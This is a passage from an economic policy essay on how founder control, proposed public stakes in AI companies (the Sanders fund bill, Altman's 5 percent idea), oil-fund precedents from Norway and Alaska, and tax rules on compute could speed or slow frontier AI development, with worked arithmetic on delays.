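Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the founders as ceding control of the board to outside experts. It is less clear that they cede control under the arrangement that investors bought into three years later. The trust elects three of the seven directors. The shareholders elect another three, but the seven founders control that vote through a jointly held special share that always carries 50.1 percent of it. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

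Gadinis concluded that the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point, since it can't direct everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing and found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a competent governance body but not an AI safety body. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the founders keep control until about three years after the number of them at the company falls below three.

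Whether Anthropic slows down therefore depends mainly on seven people. Together they own about 10 percent of it, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and they have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If all their wealth were in Anthropic shares, they would keep about $30 billion. The promise may do little to reduce their desire to win if they want money for their causes as much as for themselves, an argument Larks made about the windfall clause.

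### What Anthropic told its investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic is unusually frank that safety could cost shareholders money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft in which the company said its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of its shares. The warning will make it hard for shareholders to complain later that they didn't know.

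The same document also gives reasons to expect fast development. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and so its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic said the returns on its safety spending were unclear, though it believes the market will reward safe systems. In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety. Mowshowitz read the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging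 that capability could outpace safety.

Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it to develop AI quickly than its shareholders do. It has agreed to buy about $500 billion of chips and data centre capacity according to the Los Angeles Times, or about $800 billion according to Zvi Mowshowitz. It must pay much of this whether or not it uses the compute. Even the lower figure, spread over ten years, comes to $50 billion a year, while revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion. Revenue was growing quickly, and the latest quarter's $16.8 billion is equivalent to $67 billion a year. But with bills this large, Anthropic can't let its products fall behind for long. It could move compute from research to serving customers and still pay, as long as customers kept buying the older models.

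On the other hand, Anthropic has a lot of cash. It had spent less than $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by June. In November it sold shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private sale, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The buyers in the private sale were to be Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies, CoinTurk reported, citing CNBC. Most of these companies profit when AI laboratories buy more compute. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the money made this easier.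 It could well do so for a year or two, since a company with cash doesn't have to impress investors until its next funding round.

So far Anthropic has done little to act on the promise except reportedly delay its next training run. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, most of Anthropic's proposals on pace depend on the whole industry joining in. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company called for a coordinated slowdown in June, three days after it filed confidentially for its listing, and released two new models five days after the call. Critics took the call as marketing, or as an attempt to hold back competitors while Anthropic was ahead. The timing is equally consistent with Anthropic sincerely wanting a common rule and refusing to slow down without one, which is what Gan's model would predict of any laboratory in a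 race.

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic had for sale, and the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day, although they could never outvote the founders and had read that safety might cost them money. OpenAI's backers had also accepted control by a nonprofit for years, and still do, but they would not keep accepting a limit on their gains. Shares without control seem easier to sell than shares without a full claim on the profits, so founders who want the freedom to develop AI slowly can probably get it from investors. The founders can then decide whether to use that freedom, unless someone else gains a say, as the government would under some proposals for a public stake.

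## Public ownership: the 2026 proposals for AI companies and the record of oil

Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI's Sam Altman and President Trump all suggested in 2026 that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. They disagreed about how large the stake should be and whether it should carry voting rights. Both could affect the pace of AI development, sometimes in opposite directions. Public stakes are usually held through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. Norway and Alaska have long run such funds on oil money, and their history offers some evidence about whether a public that shares in the profits will choose slower development.

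### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont (not the Sanders who wrote with Schneier), introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. Any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Its existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake in the company.

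The government would receive half of every class of share. This should make it harder for founders to keep control through a special share, as Anthropic's founders do.

The levy would cover data centres, their chips and networking equipment, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have 90 days to separate the AI part, and only that part would owe the levy.

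Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated the fund's initial value at $7 trillion, which implies that the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion that spring, so most of the fund's holdings would be in other companies, including those that sell chips and computing power to the AI laboratories.

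Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American. The payments would not require the fund to sell any shares.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the commission's seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

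Sanders wants to influence the pace of AI development, which was not OpenAI's aim when it capped its investors' returns. In the announcement he said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". In September he and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a much more direct restriction than public ownership, described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Their bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations.

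The ownership bill has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it under friendlier leadership, since Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

However, public ownership does not seem to be high on the new majority's agenda. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), listed safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules among the leading proposals. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*, citing Reuters, added electricity bills and legal liability. Any legislation would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

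### Altman's 5 percent and Trump's "I might"

Altman's idea is much smaller. In early July the Financial Times reported that he had suggested giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI, with other leading American developers giving up equal stakes. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) put the value of OpenAI's stake at about $42.6 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that stake's value each year would give each American about $6 a year.

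Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman suspected in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted insurance against regulation, among other things. No company has announced a deal since, and in July a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

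Trump has been enthusiastic but vague. In June he said he was talking to the companies about giving "pieces" of them to the public, and that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better", according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’*. When TIME asked him in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". He pointed to the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He has also rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China.

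The Intel deal also differs from the Sanders bill in that the government paid $8.9 billion for its shares. Canada will similarly invest up to C$1.6 billion, in stages, in the AI developer Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. A government that buys new shares gives the company more money for compute, so this kind of public ownership most likely speeds up AI development.

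### New capital

A public stake that takes the same fraction of every laboratory is a proportional levy, so it does not reduce any laboratory's incentive to outpace the others. Public ownership would have to affect the pace of AI development in some other way, possibly by changing the price of new capital.

If a government took shares once, it would make past investors poorer and would probably discourage new ones too, because they are unlikely to be sure that it would never do so again. An investor who sees a one-in-five chance of another 50 percent levy within five years expects to keep, on average, only nine tenths of the proceeds. To earn 10 percent a year over that period, the investor needs a project that returns about 12.3 percent a year before any levy. If the feared levy were 5 percent, 10.2 percent would be enough.

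Under the Sanders bill, part of this fear would certainly come true. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number, although the bill's supporters describe the tax as a one-time levy. Suppose that, after the first levy, a laboratory is worth $900 billion, split equally between the fund and private owners. It then sells $100 billion of new shares to build a data centre that adds X billion dollars to its value.

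- The company is now worth 900 + X.
- The fund receives enough free shares to keep its half, which is (900 + X)/2.
- The new investors hold shares worth 100.
- The earlier private owners have the rest, (900 + X)/2 − 100. This is at least the 450 they started with only if X is at least 200.

The data centre therefore has to add two dollars of value for every dollar it costs, whereas one dollar would be enough without the levy on later shares. A data centre that cost $100 billion and added $150 billion would be a good investment for the company as a whole, but the company's private owners would lose $25 billion by selling shares to pay for it.

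This could slow AI development considerably at laboratories that raise their money by selling shares, as Anthropic did in November. Shares issued to employees count too, so paying researchers in stock would also cost the owners more. But companies could avoid much of the effect by borrowing or by paying for data centres out of revenue, because the fund, as owner of half the company, would then bear half the cost.

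The rule on separating AI businesses could matter as much as the levy. Google's parent could no longer own both an AI laboratory and its search engine, so the laboratory would lose funding from the profits of search advertising. It might still borrow or sell shares, but it would have to persuade outside lenders or investors to pay for the compute that its parent now buys.

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. Sanders's bill includes a rule against avoiding the levy by moving a company's legal home overseas. A foreign company that took over an American laboratory would still count as American if the same shareholders owned most of it, unless it had substantial business in its new home country. But investors could still back a different laboratory overseas, and the levy would then slow American companies more than it slowed frontier AI development overall.

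### Votes

With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but not force one through. Shareholders don't normally vote on training runs, so the commission would have to act through its directors. If those directors held half the seats, they could block a new data centre or a share sale, but not halt a project that the board had already approved. If the commission's members shared Trump's view of the race with China, their directors could also use the veto to stop a laboratory from joining an agreement to slow down.

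The fund would own half of every competing laboratory, which is its most unusual feature. When one laboratory took a customer from another, its private owners would gain, but the fund's gain in one holding would be offset by a loss in the other. The fund would also lose if one laboratory caused a catastrophe that ruined the rest. It would therefore have much less reason than an ordinary shareholder to want any particular laboratory to beat the others.

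Gan's formula gives a rough sense of how large this effect could be. Suppose three laboratories each give equal weight to their private owners and to the fund. A dollar earned by a rival then counts half as much as a dollar the laboratory earns itself, and the hurdle falls from 8.3 percent a month in Gan's baseline to 2.25 percent. In the earlier table, hurdles of 4.5 and 0.75 percent corresponded to takeoff periods of 29 and 55 months, so the period here would fall between those two, instead of being 18 months.

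But the bill rules out most of this. The commission may not use its votes to coordinate how competing companies compete, or in any way that has that effect. This is a normal safeguard against price-fixing, and without it the government could run the whole industry as a cartel. The rule would also make it risky for the commission to ask all the laboratories to slow down together, which is the only way to slow them down without leaving any behind. The commission could argue that it was voting for public safety, one of its stated goals, and the courts would have to decide whether that justified the vote.

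### A public that profits from speed

The third effect is on voters. In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, about 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Some of them might change their minds if they received a yearly cheque from the industry, as Trump evidently hopes.

Under the Sanders bill, each person would receive a noticeable annual payment, starting at about $1,030. If the taxed companies grew by 30 percent a year, the payment would reach $3,800 after five years. If a slowdown cut their growth to 10 percent, it would reach only $1,660, and a family of four would receive about $8,700 a year less. With 5 percent stakes in the same companies, the family would lose about $870 a year. The value of the Sanders fund would also depend on how much compute the laboratories kept buying, because so much of the fund would be in chips and data centres.

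The government would have a similar conflict of interest. When Altman's idea became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. The government already had considerable power over releases without owning a stake. In June Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive, and restored it only after taking steps to satisfy officials about safety.

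An example shows how much depends on votes. Suppose a laboratory will be worth $1,000 billion if it starts its next training run now, and $900 billion if it first spends six months on safety tests. The tests would spare the public $200 billion in expected harm.

| Public stake | Private owners' loss from waiting | Public's net gain from waiting | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $200 billion | Start now |
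| 5 percent, no votes | $95 billion | $195 billion | Start now |
| 50 percent, no votes | $50 billion | $150 billion | Start now |
| 50 percent, with votes | $50 billion | $150 billion | The fund can insist on the tests |

Income rights alone do not change the decision, because the private owners still lose a tenth of what they have by waiting. Their loss is smaller only because they own less. In every row, the public gains more from waiting than the private owners lose, but it can act on this as a shareholder only when it has enough votes.

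Income rights do change how much the public wants to wait. If the tests would prevent only $40 billion of harm, a public with no stake would still want them, but a public that owned half the laboratory would lose $50 billion to avoid that harm and would be better off without them. If the laboratory also had to sell shares to pay for the training run, the levy on new shares would make the run less attractive, even if the public had no votes. So a stake that pays income but carries no votes can slow AI development by making capital scarcer, or speed it up by winning public support, but it gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

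### How much control citizens would have

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the forms in which public money can reach citizens by how much control over companies each one gives. It considers a future in which machines do most of the work and owners of capital receive most of the income.

Of the three main options, a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives citizens the least control over companies, because they can influence them only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also act as a shareholder, and it keeps its votes and dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens more direct control, because they own the shares and vote and collect dividends themselves.

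Trammell and Ho add that this order isn't strict. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of separate small shareholders would have. The fund probably does give citizens more control over the pace of AI development, because it can hire experts and cast all its votes together. A person with a few shares in a laboratory can't delay a training run and has little reason to learn about one.

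Direct ownership might even make a slowdown harder, because citizens would see the cost in their personal accounts but no individual would have enough votes to obtain the safety benefit. Some versions of the current proposals lean toward direct ownership. Axios mentioned that shares from Altman's plan could go into "Trump accounts", and that Anthropic had supported universal capital accounts in a recent paper.

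Trammell and Ho's most extreme option gives each citizen some equipment and a device that can shut it down. They know that this sounds cartoonish and that building switches into vital infrastructure would be very risky. They argue that workers could once win concessions by striking, and that people whose labour no longer matters might need another way to stop production. No other option on their list would let citizens halt machines themselves, without going through a government or a company board.

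Other countries may not need this much protection. Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already support many people whose labour they do not value highly, especially the elderly, and that this need not end. A country that can rely on its government can slow AI development by law and pay people in cash, so shares in AI companies matter more where people expect the law to fail.

### Norway's moderate pace

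Sanders cites the Norwegian and Alaskan funds as examples to follow. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) objected that both depend on oil and gas drilling, which Sanders opposes. That dependence makes the funds useful for studying pace, because Norway and Alaska both had to decide how fast to extract a resource that was making the public rich.

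Norway at first chose to limit how fast it extracted petroleum. Its first large field, Ekofisk, started production in 1971. In 1974 the finance ministry told parliament that the country should extract petroleum at a moderate pace, because a sudden boom could push up wages and prices, draw workers away from other industries and disrupt small communities. The government treated about 90 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year as an upper limit.

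The state also took most of the profit. It founded an oil company, Statoil, in 1972 and generally gave it at least half of each new production licence. A special tax introduced in 1975 raised the total rate on petroleum profits to about three quarters. Norway in the 1970s therefore had roughly the public share that Sanders wants in AI companies, a high tax, and an explicit policy of developing its oil slowly.

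Output still grew from a little over half the limit in 1980 to well over twice the limit at its peak in 2004, passing it around the end of the 1980s. The limit hardly restrained production, since the government had stopped relying on it by the time production got that high. A fall in oil prices in 1986 had also made the country keener on revenue.

Norway's later fund may have made the faster pace of extraction easier to accept by providing a better way to manage and share the gains. In 1983 a government committee suggested that the state could save its oil income in a fund and control how quickly it spent the money, instead of controlling how quickly companies extracted the oil. Parliament created the fund in 1990. Politicians had wanted a moderate pace largely to protect the economy from a large inflow of money, and saving the money abroad dealt with much of that problem at any rate of extraction.

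Drilling also stayed profitable despite the high tax. Norway now taxes petroleum profits at 78 percent, but it lets companies deduct their investments at close to that rate. If a field costs $1 billion and brings in $1.5 billion, the company in effect pays $220 million and receives $330 million, the same 50 percent return it would earn without the tax. Under the Sanders bill, by contrast, the fund would get half of any new shares without paying for them. The Norwegian tax is therefore good evidence that a state can take most of an industry's profit without slowing it, but not that the Sanders levy would have so little effect.

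Norway's government held oil extraction back in the 1970s through its control over licences. It offered companies few areas at a time and kept the waters north of the 62nd parallel closed to drilling until 1980. It still has this kind of power, and in 2020, when demand for oil collapsed, it ordered a temporary cut in output from its offshore fields. The nearest equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to build a data centre or start a training run, which a government can do without owning any shares.

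### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is a more direct test of whether a yearly payment changes what voters want. A 1976 constitutional amendment set aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties for a fund that has paid residents a dividend since 1982. According to Sanders's bill, the payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

There is good evidence that Alaskans will defend the dividend itself. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed it, hoped that people with a personal stake in the fund would stop politicians from spending it. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters opposed letting the state use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

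The evidence that it made Alaskans favour more drilling is much weaker. They have often sided with the oil companies. In 2014 they narrowly voted to keep a tax cut for producers, and in 2020 about 58 percent of voters rejected a higher tax on the largest fields. In both campaigns the industry argued that higher taxes would reduce investment and output.

But a voter who cared only about the dividend might well have chosen the higher tax in 2020. The state had been cutting dividends since 2016 to balance its budget, and more oil revenue would have eased the pressure to cut them further. Oil also gave Alaskans jobs and paid for most of their government, which allowed the state to abolish its income tax in 1980, two years before the first dividend. Neither vote separates the effect of the dividend from these other reasons to support the industry.

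Alaska's dividend formula also gives residents little reason to want more wells. The payments depend mainly on the fund's investments around the world. If a new field brought in an extra $1 billion in royalties, a quarter of it, $250 million, would go into the fund. If the fund then paid out 5 percent of that amount annually to about 600,000 residents, each would receive roughly $20 more a year.

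Sanders's fund would expose people to the industry much more directly, because its assets would be shares in AI companies. An AI dividend would therefore probably turn voters against a slowdown more strongly than Alaska's experience suggests. The commission could copy Alaska and Norway by selling AI shares and buying others, which would make the public's income less dependent on rapid AI progress. But it would lose shareholder votes with every share it sold, so to keep the power to slow the companies, it would also have to keep a large financial interest in their success.

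### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

A country that leaves its oil in the ground still has the oil. If the price stays level and the interest rate is 5 percent, delaying production from a field by a year costs the owner about 5 percent of the field's value. Waiting can be profitable if the price rises. Oil may also lose value, for instance if the world turns to other fuels, but usually slowly enough that a year's delay isn't ruinous.

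Norway could safely extract its oil at a moderate pace partly because nobody else could drill its fields while it waited. A lead in AI is much easier to lose. Better methods soon let rivals match a model with far less compute, and American laboratories are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could lose their whole lead if they stopped for a year while others continued.

Oil is a better comparison where several owners shared one reservoir. When prospectors found the huge East Texas field in 1930, each landowner could keep whatever came up through their wells, including oil that had flowed from under a neighbour's land, so anyone who waited to drill lost oil to their neighbours. Producers drilled so fast that the price collapsed, and in August 1931 the governor sent in the National Guard to shut the wells. The rush came under control over the next few years as state and federal authorities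 enforced limits on how much each producer could pump.

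## Taxes, tax breaks and the cost of capital

A tax changes the cost of building but lets each company decide how much to build, unlike the Texas quotas, which limited how much oil producers could pump. A tax delays frontier AI only if it makes compute more expensive or leaves companies with less money, companies buy less compute as a result, and the shortfall delays the next model. The effect can shrink at every step. American tax law currently encourages building by making data centres cheaper.

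### What the 2025 tax law is worth on a data centre

In July 2025 Congress permanently restored immediate expensing for most business equipment. A company that buys chips can deduct their full cost from its taxable profit in the year it starts using them, instead of spreading the deduction over several years.

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. Immediate expensing cuts its tax bill by $2.1 billion in the first year. The ordinary depreciation schedule for computers would save it the same total, but only $420 million in the first year and the rest over the next five. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the slower savings are worth about $1.79 billion today. Expensing is therefore worth about $310 million more to the company, or 3 percent of the price of the chips.

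The building that houses the chips doesn't qualify for expensing, so its owner deducts the cost over 39 years. If equipment makes up 70 percent of a data centre's cost, expensing is worth about 2 percent of the whole project.

US tax law now lets companies deduct the full cost of research done in the United States in the year they spend the money, rather than over five years as it had required since 2022. The change is worth about 4 percent of what a laboratory spends on that research. Companies must still spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years, which gives them a reason to keep their researchers in the United States.

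A laboratory with no taxable profit can't use the deductions until it makes one. The immediate benefit goes mainly to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which earn large profits from other businesses. They may pass some of it on to the laboratories that rent their chips.

Expensing also weakens the effect of a higher tax rate on new investment. At the current 21 percent rate, a company that deducts a dollar of equipment at once pays 79 cents of the cost and keeps 79 cents of every dollar the equipment earns. If Congress raised the rate to 35 percent, both figures would fall to 65 cents, and a project that was worth building before would still be worth building. Norway's petroleum tax works similarly. The higher rate would take more cash from the company's existing profits, but ending expensing would do more to discourage new data centres.

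### Taxes on profits, output and compute

Most proposals for AI taxes aim to raise or share money, and any delay to AI development would be a side effect. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue that the public should count as a co-owner of AI and that taxing AI is the best way to achieve this. How such a tax would affect the pace of AI development depends on what the government taxes.

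A tax on AI output applies to the use of finished models. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which the government might take 3 percent of the revenue each time a customer used a model. At Anthropic's latest revenue rate of about $67 billion a year, the tax would come to about $2 billion a year. Even if Anthropic passed none of this on to customers and took it all from a compute budget of $50 billion, it would lose only 4 percent of its compute.

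A much higher output tax would make it less profitable to serve customers, which would give laboratories a reason to move chips into research. The tax would slow adoption but might bring the next model sooner.

A tax on research compute gives laboratories the opposite incentive. One proposal would place a progressive tax and a hard cap on the compute that companies use for research and development, and limit the size of individual training runs. It would tax the deployment of highly capable models separately, to slow the displacement of workers. The government could adjust both taxes as it learned more about the dangers.

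Tax inspectors would then have to decide what counts as research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw that boundary for limits on compute. They want a definition that companies can't escape by relabeling their work. They would rather include some harmless activity than miss work that speeds up AI, and they largely ignore activities that need little compute. A tax on research would need the same kind of definition, because a laboratory could lower its tax bill by describing a capability experiment as product testing or safety work.

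### How companies have responded to taxes

The best-known study of expensing is *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, a 2017 paper by the economists Eric Zwick and James Mahon. They used the tax records of more than 120,000 American companies to study two periods in which Congress let businesses deduct part of the cost of equipment early. The policy is worth most to industries that buy long-lived equipment, because they would otherwise wait longest for their deductions. Zwick and Mahon compared those industries with others whose equipment wears out sooner.

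"Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior" found that the bonus depreciation tax break raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to ineligible equipment, by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010. The response was large given that, in the later period, the tax break saved firms only roughly two to three cents per dollar of equipment, about as much as expensing saves on AI chips.

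In Zwick and Mahon's study, small companies responded 95 percent more than big ones, and even the big ones were mostly far smaller than Microsoft or Amazon. AI chips also have short lives for tax purposes, like the equipment in the study's comparison group. If Congress ended expensing, equipment purchases would therefore probably fall by no more than about a tenth.

Companies also responded strongly when the tax break gave them cash immediately, and hardly at all when the benefit came later. This suggests that many of them lacked cash or paid close attention to it. The technology giants would therefore probably have responded little a few years ago, when they had more money than they could easily spend. Now that their investment has used up most of their free cash flow, they may respond more like the companies in the study.

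*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, by Akcigit, Grigsby, Nicholas and Stantcheva, provides the longest record of taxes and innovation. They followed American inventors who had patented since 1920 and matched them to the taxes in their states. Among other methods, they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border to separate the effect of taxes from other differences between states. In the 2018 version of the paper, a rise of one percentage point in a state's corporate tax rate was associated with about 6 percent fewer patents, and the same rise in personal income tax with about 4 percent fewer. The average quality of the patents didn't change.

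These figures would greatly exaggerate the effect of a national tax, because part of the loss in one state came from inventors moving to another. A researcher can avoid California's taxes by moving to Texas, but not a federal tax. The study also found that inventors were less sensitive to taxes where many others worked in their field, as is the case for AI researchers in San Francisco. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI, since laboratories keep many of their best methods secret.

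Neither study covers companies competing for a prize that might be worth trillions of dollars. It is tempting to assume that such companies would ignore a tax, but a simple contest suggests otherwise. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model laboratories that buy compute to improve their chance of winning. Leave out the risk of disaster for the moment, and suppose that each laboratory's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute in the race. With n identical laboratories, a prize worth V and a price r for each unit of compute, a laboratory that buys X units expects to gain

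V × X/(total compute) − rX

Each laboratory stops buying when another unit adds as much to the cost as to the expected prize. When all of them do this, each spends

rX = V(n − 1)/n²

In this equation, the price of compute does not affect how much each laboratory spends. Three laboratories competing for $900 billion would each spend $200 billion. If a tax raised the price of compute by 20 percent, each would still spend $200 billion but would get a sixth less compute. A compute tax therefore reduces the amount of compute that laboratories buy, even when the prize is huge.

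Expensing also matters a great deal here. A 50 percent tax on profits halves the prize, so it would halve spending if laboratories could not deduct the compute they bought. If they could deduct all of it at once, the tax would also halve their costs, and they would spend as much as before. A proportional levy did not slow development in Gan's model because of the same cancellation. The cancellation is less complete in practice, because the losers of the race may never earn the profits needed to use their deductions.

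### From money to months

A laboratory that loses some compute can wait until growth replaces it. The delay is the time compute takes to double, multiplied by the number of doublings lost. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and the next model suddenly requires 20 percent more of it, the laboratory loses log₂(1.2), or 0.26, of a doubling and waits about 1.6 months. A 20 percent cut in available compute causes a slightly longer delay, about 1.9 months, because the remaining 80 percent has to grow by a quarter to make up the loss.

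Epoch AI has measured training compute growing fivefold a year, or doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, laboratories make up a loss a little sooner.

| Change | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| The next model needs 20% more compute | 1.6 months | 1.4 months |
| Available compute falls by 20% | 1.9 months | 1.7 months |
| Available compute falls by half | 6 months | 5.2 months |
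| Each doubling takes half as long again, over a sixteenfold increase | 12 months (36 instead of 24) | 10.3 months (31 instead of 20.7) |

If Congress ended the tax break for expensing and companies bought a tenth less compute, as guessed earlier, the next model would arrive a little over three weeks later. The 3 percent token tax would delay Anthropic by about nine days.

The same arithmetic limits how much an American tax would help foreign rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six or seven months behind, and 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Since each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than one might expect.

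A constant tax also delays every model by roughly the same amount. With a 20 percent tax, each new model might arrive six weeks late, but the gaps between models would stay the same. A government would have to keep raising the tax to stretch the doubling time from six months to nine. If companies' budgets grew as before, the rate would need to reach 59 percent after one year, 152 percent after two and 300 percent after three. A government is unlikely to plan such increases openly, but a tax could slow growth for longer if it reduced the revenue that laboratories reinvest or deterred their investors.

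Whitfill and colleagues show how much more a slowdown in growth matters than a single cut. They start from the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, so halving compute growth, from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, also halves growth in task length. If researchers contribute to algorithms as well, and their numbers keep rising at the usual rate, growth in task length falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

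Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Task length rose with compute much as the theory predicts, though the gains tailed off somewhat among the largest models. They describe this evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

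Under OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend would suggest. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. If the tailing-off among large models is real, the delays are longer still.

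These delays come from a lasting change in growth, which OpenAI expected in 2025 without any new tax, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a modest tax on chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which first measured the trend in task length, was also less pessimistic about limits on compute. It expected them to slow progress somewhat, and laboratories to make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms.

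### Better algorithms as a way round the tax

How far laboratories could make up for lost compute depends on whether their algorithms keep improving when compute is scarce. Suppose a tax cuts a laboratory's compute by 20 percent, but its compute still grows fivefold a year and its methods still improve threefold. Its effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and it recovers from the cut in one month, rather than the 1.7 months it would need with compute growth alone. If methods improve sixfold a year, it recovers in just over three weeks. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, the algorithms eventually fall behind too, and the delay returns to the full 1.7 months.

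Kaplan's December 2026 disclosures support the shorter delay. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also credits better algorithms for the small size of most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs. A tax on runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of the Claude models released that year. McCandlish has drawn a similar conclusion about regulation. IT之家 reported that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. The Sanders levy would begin at the same level.

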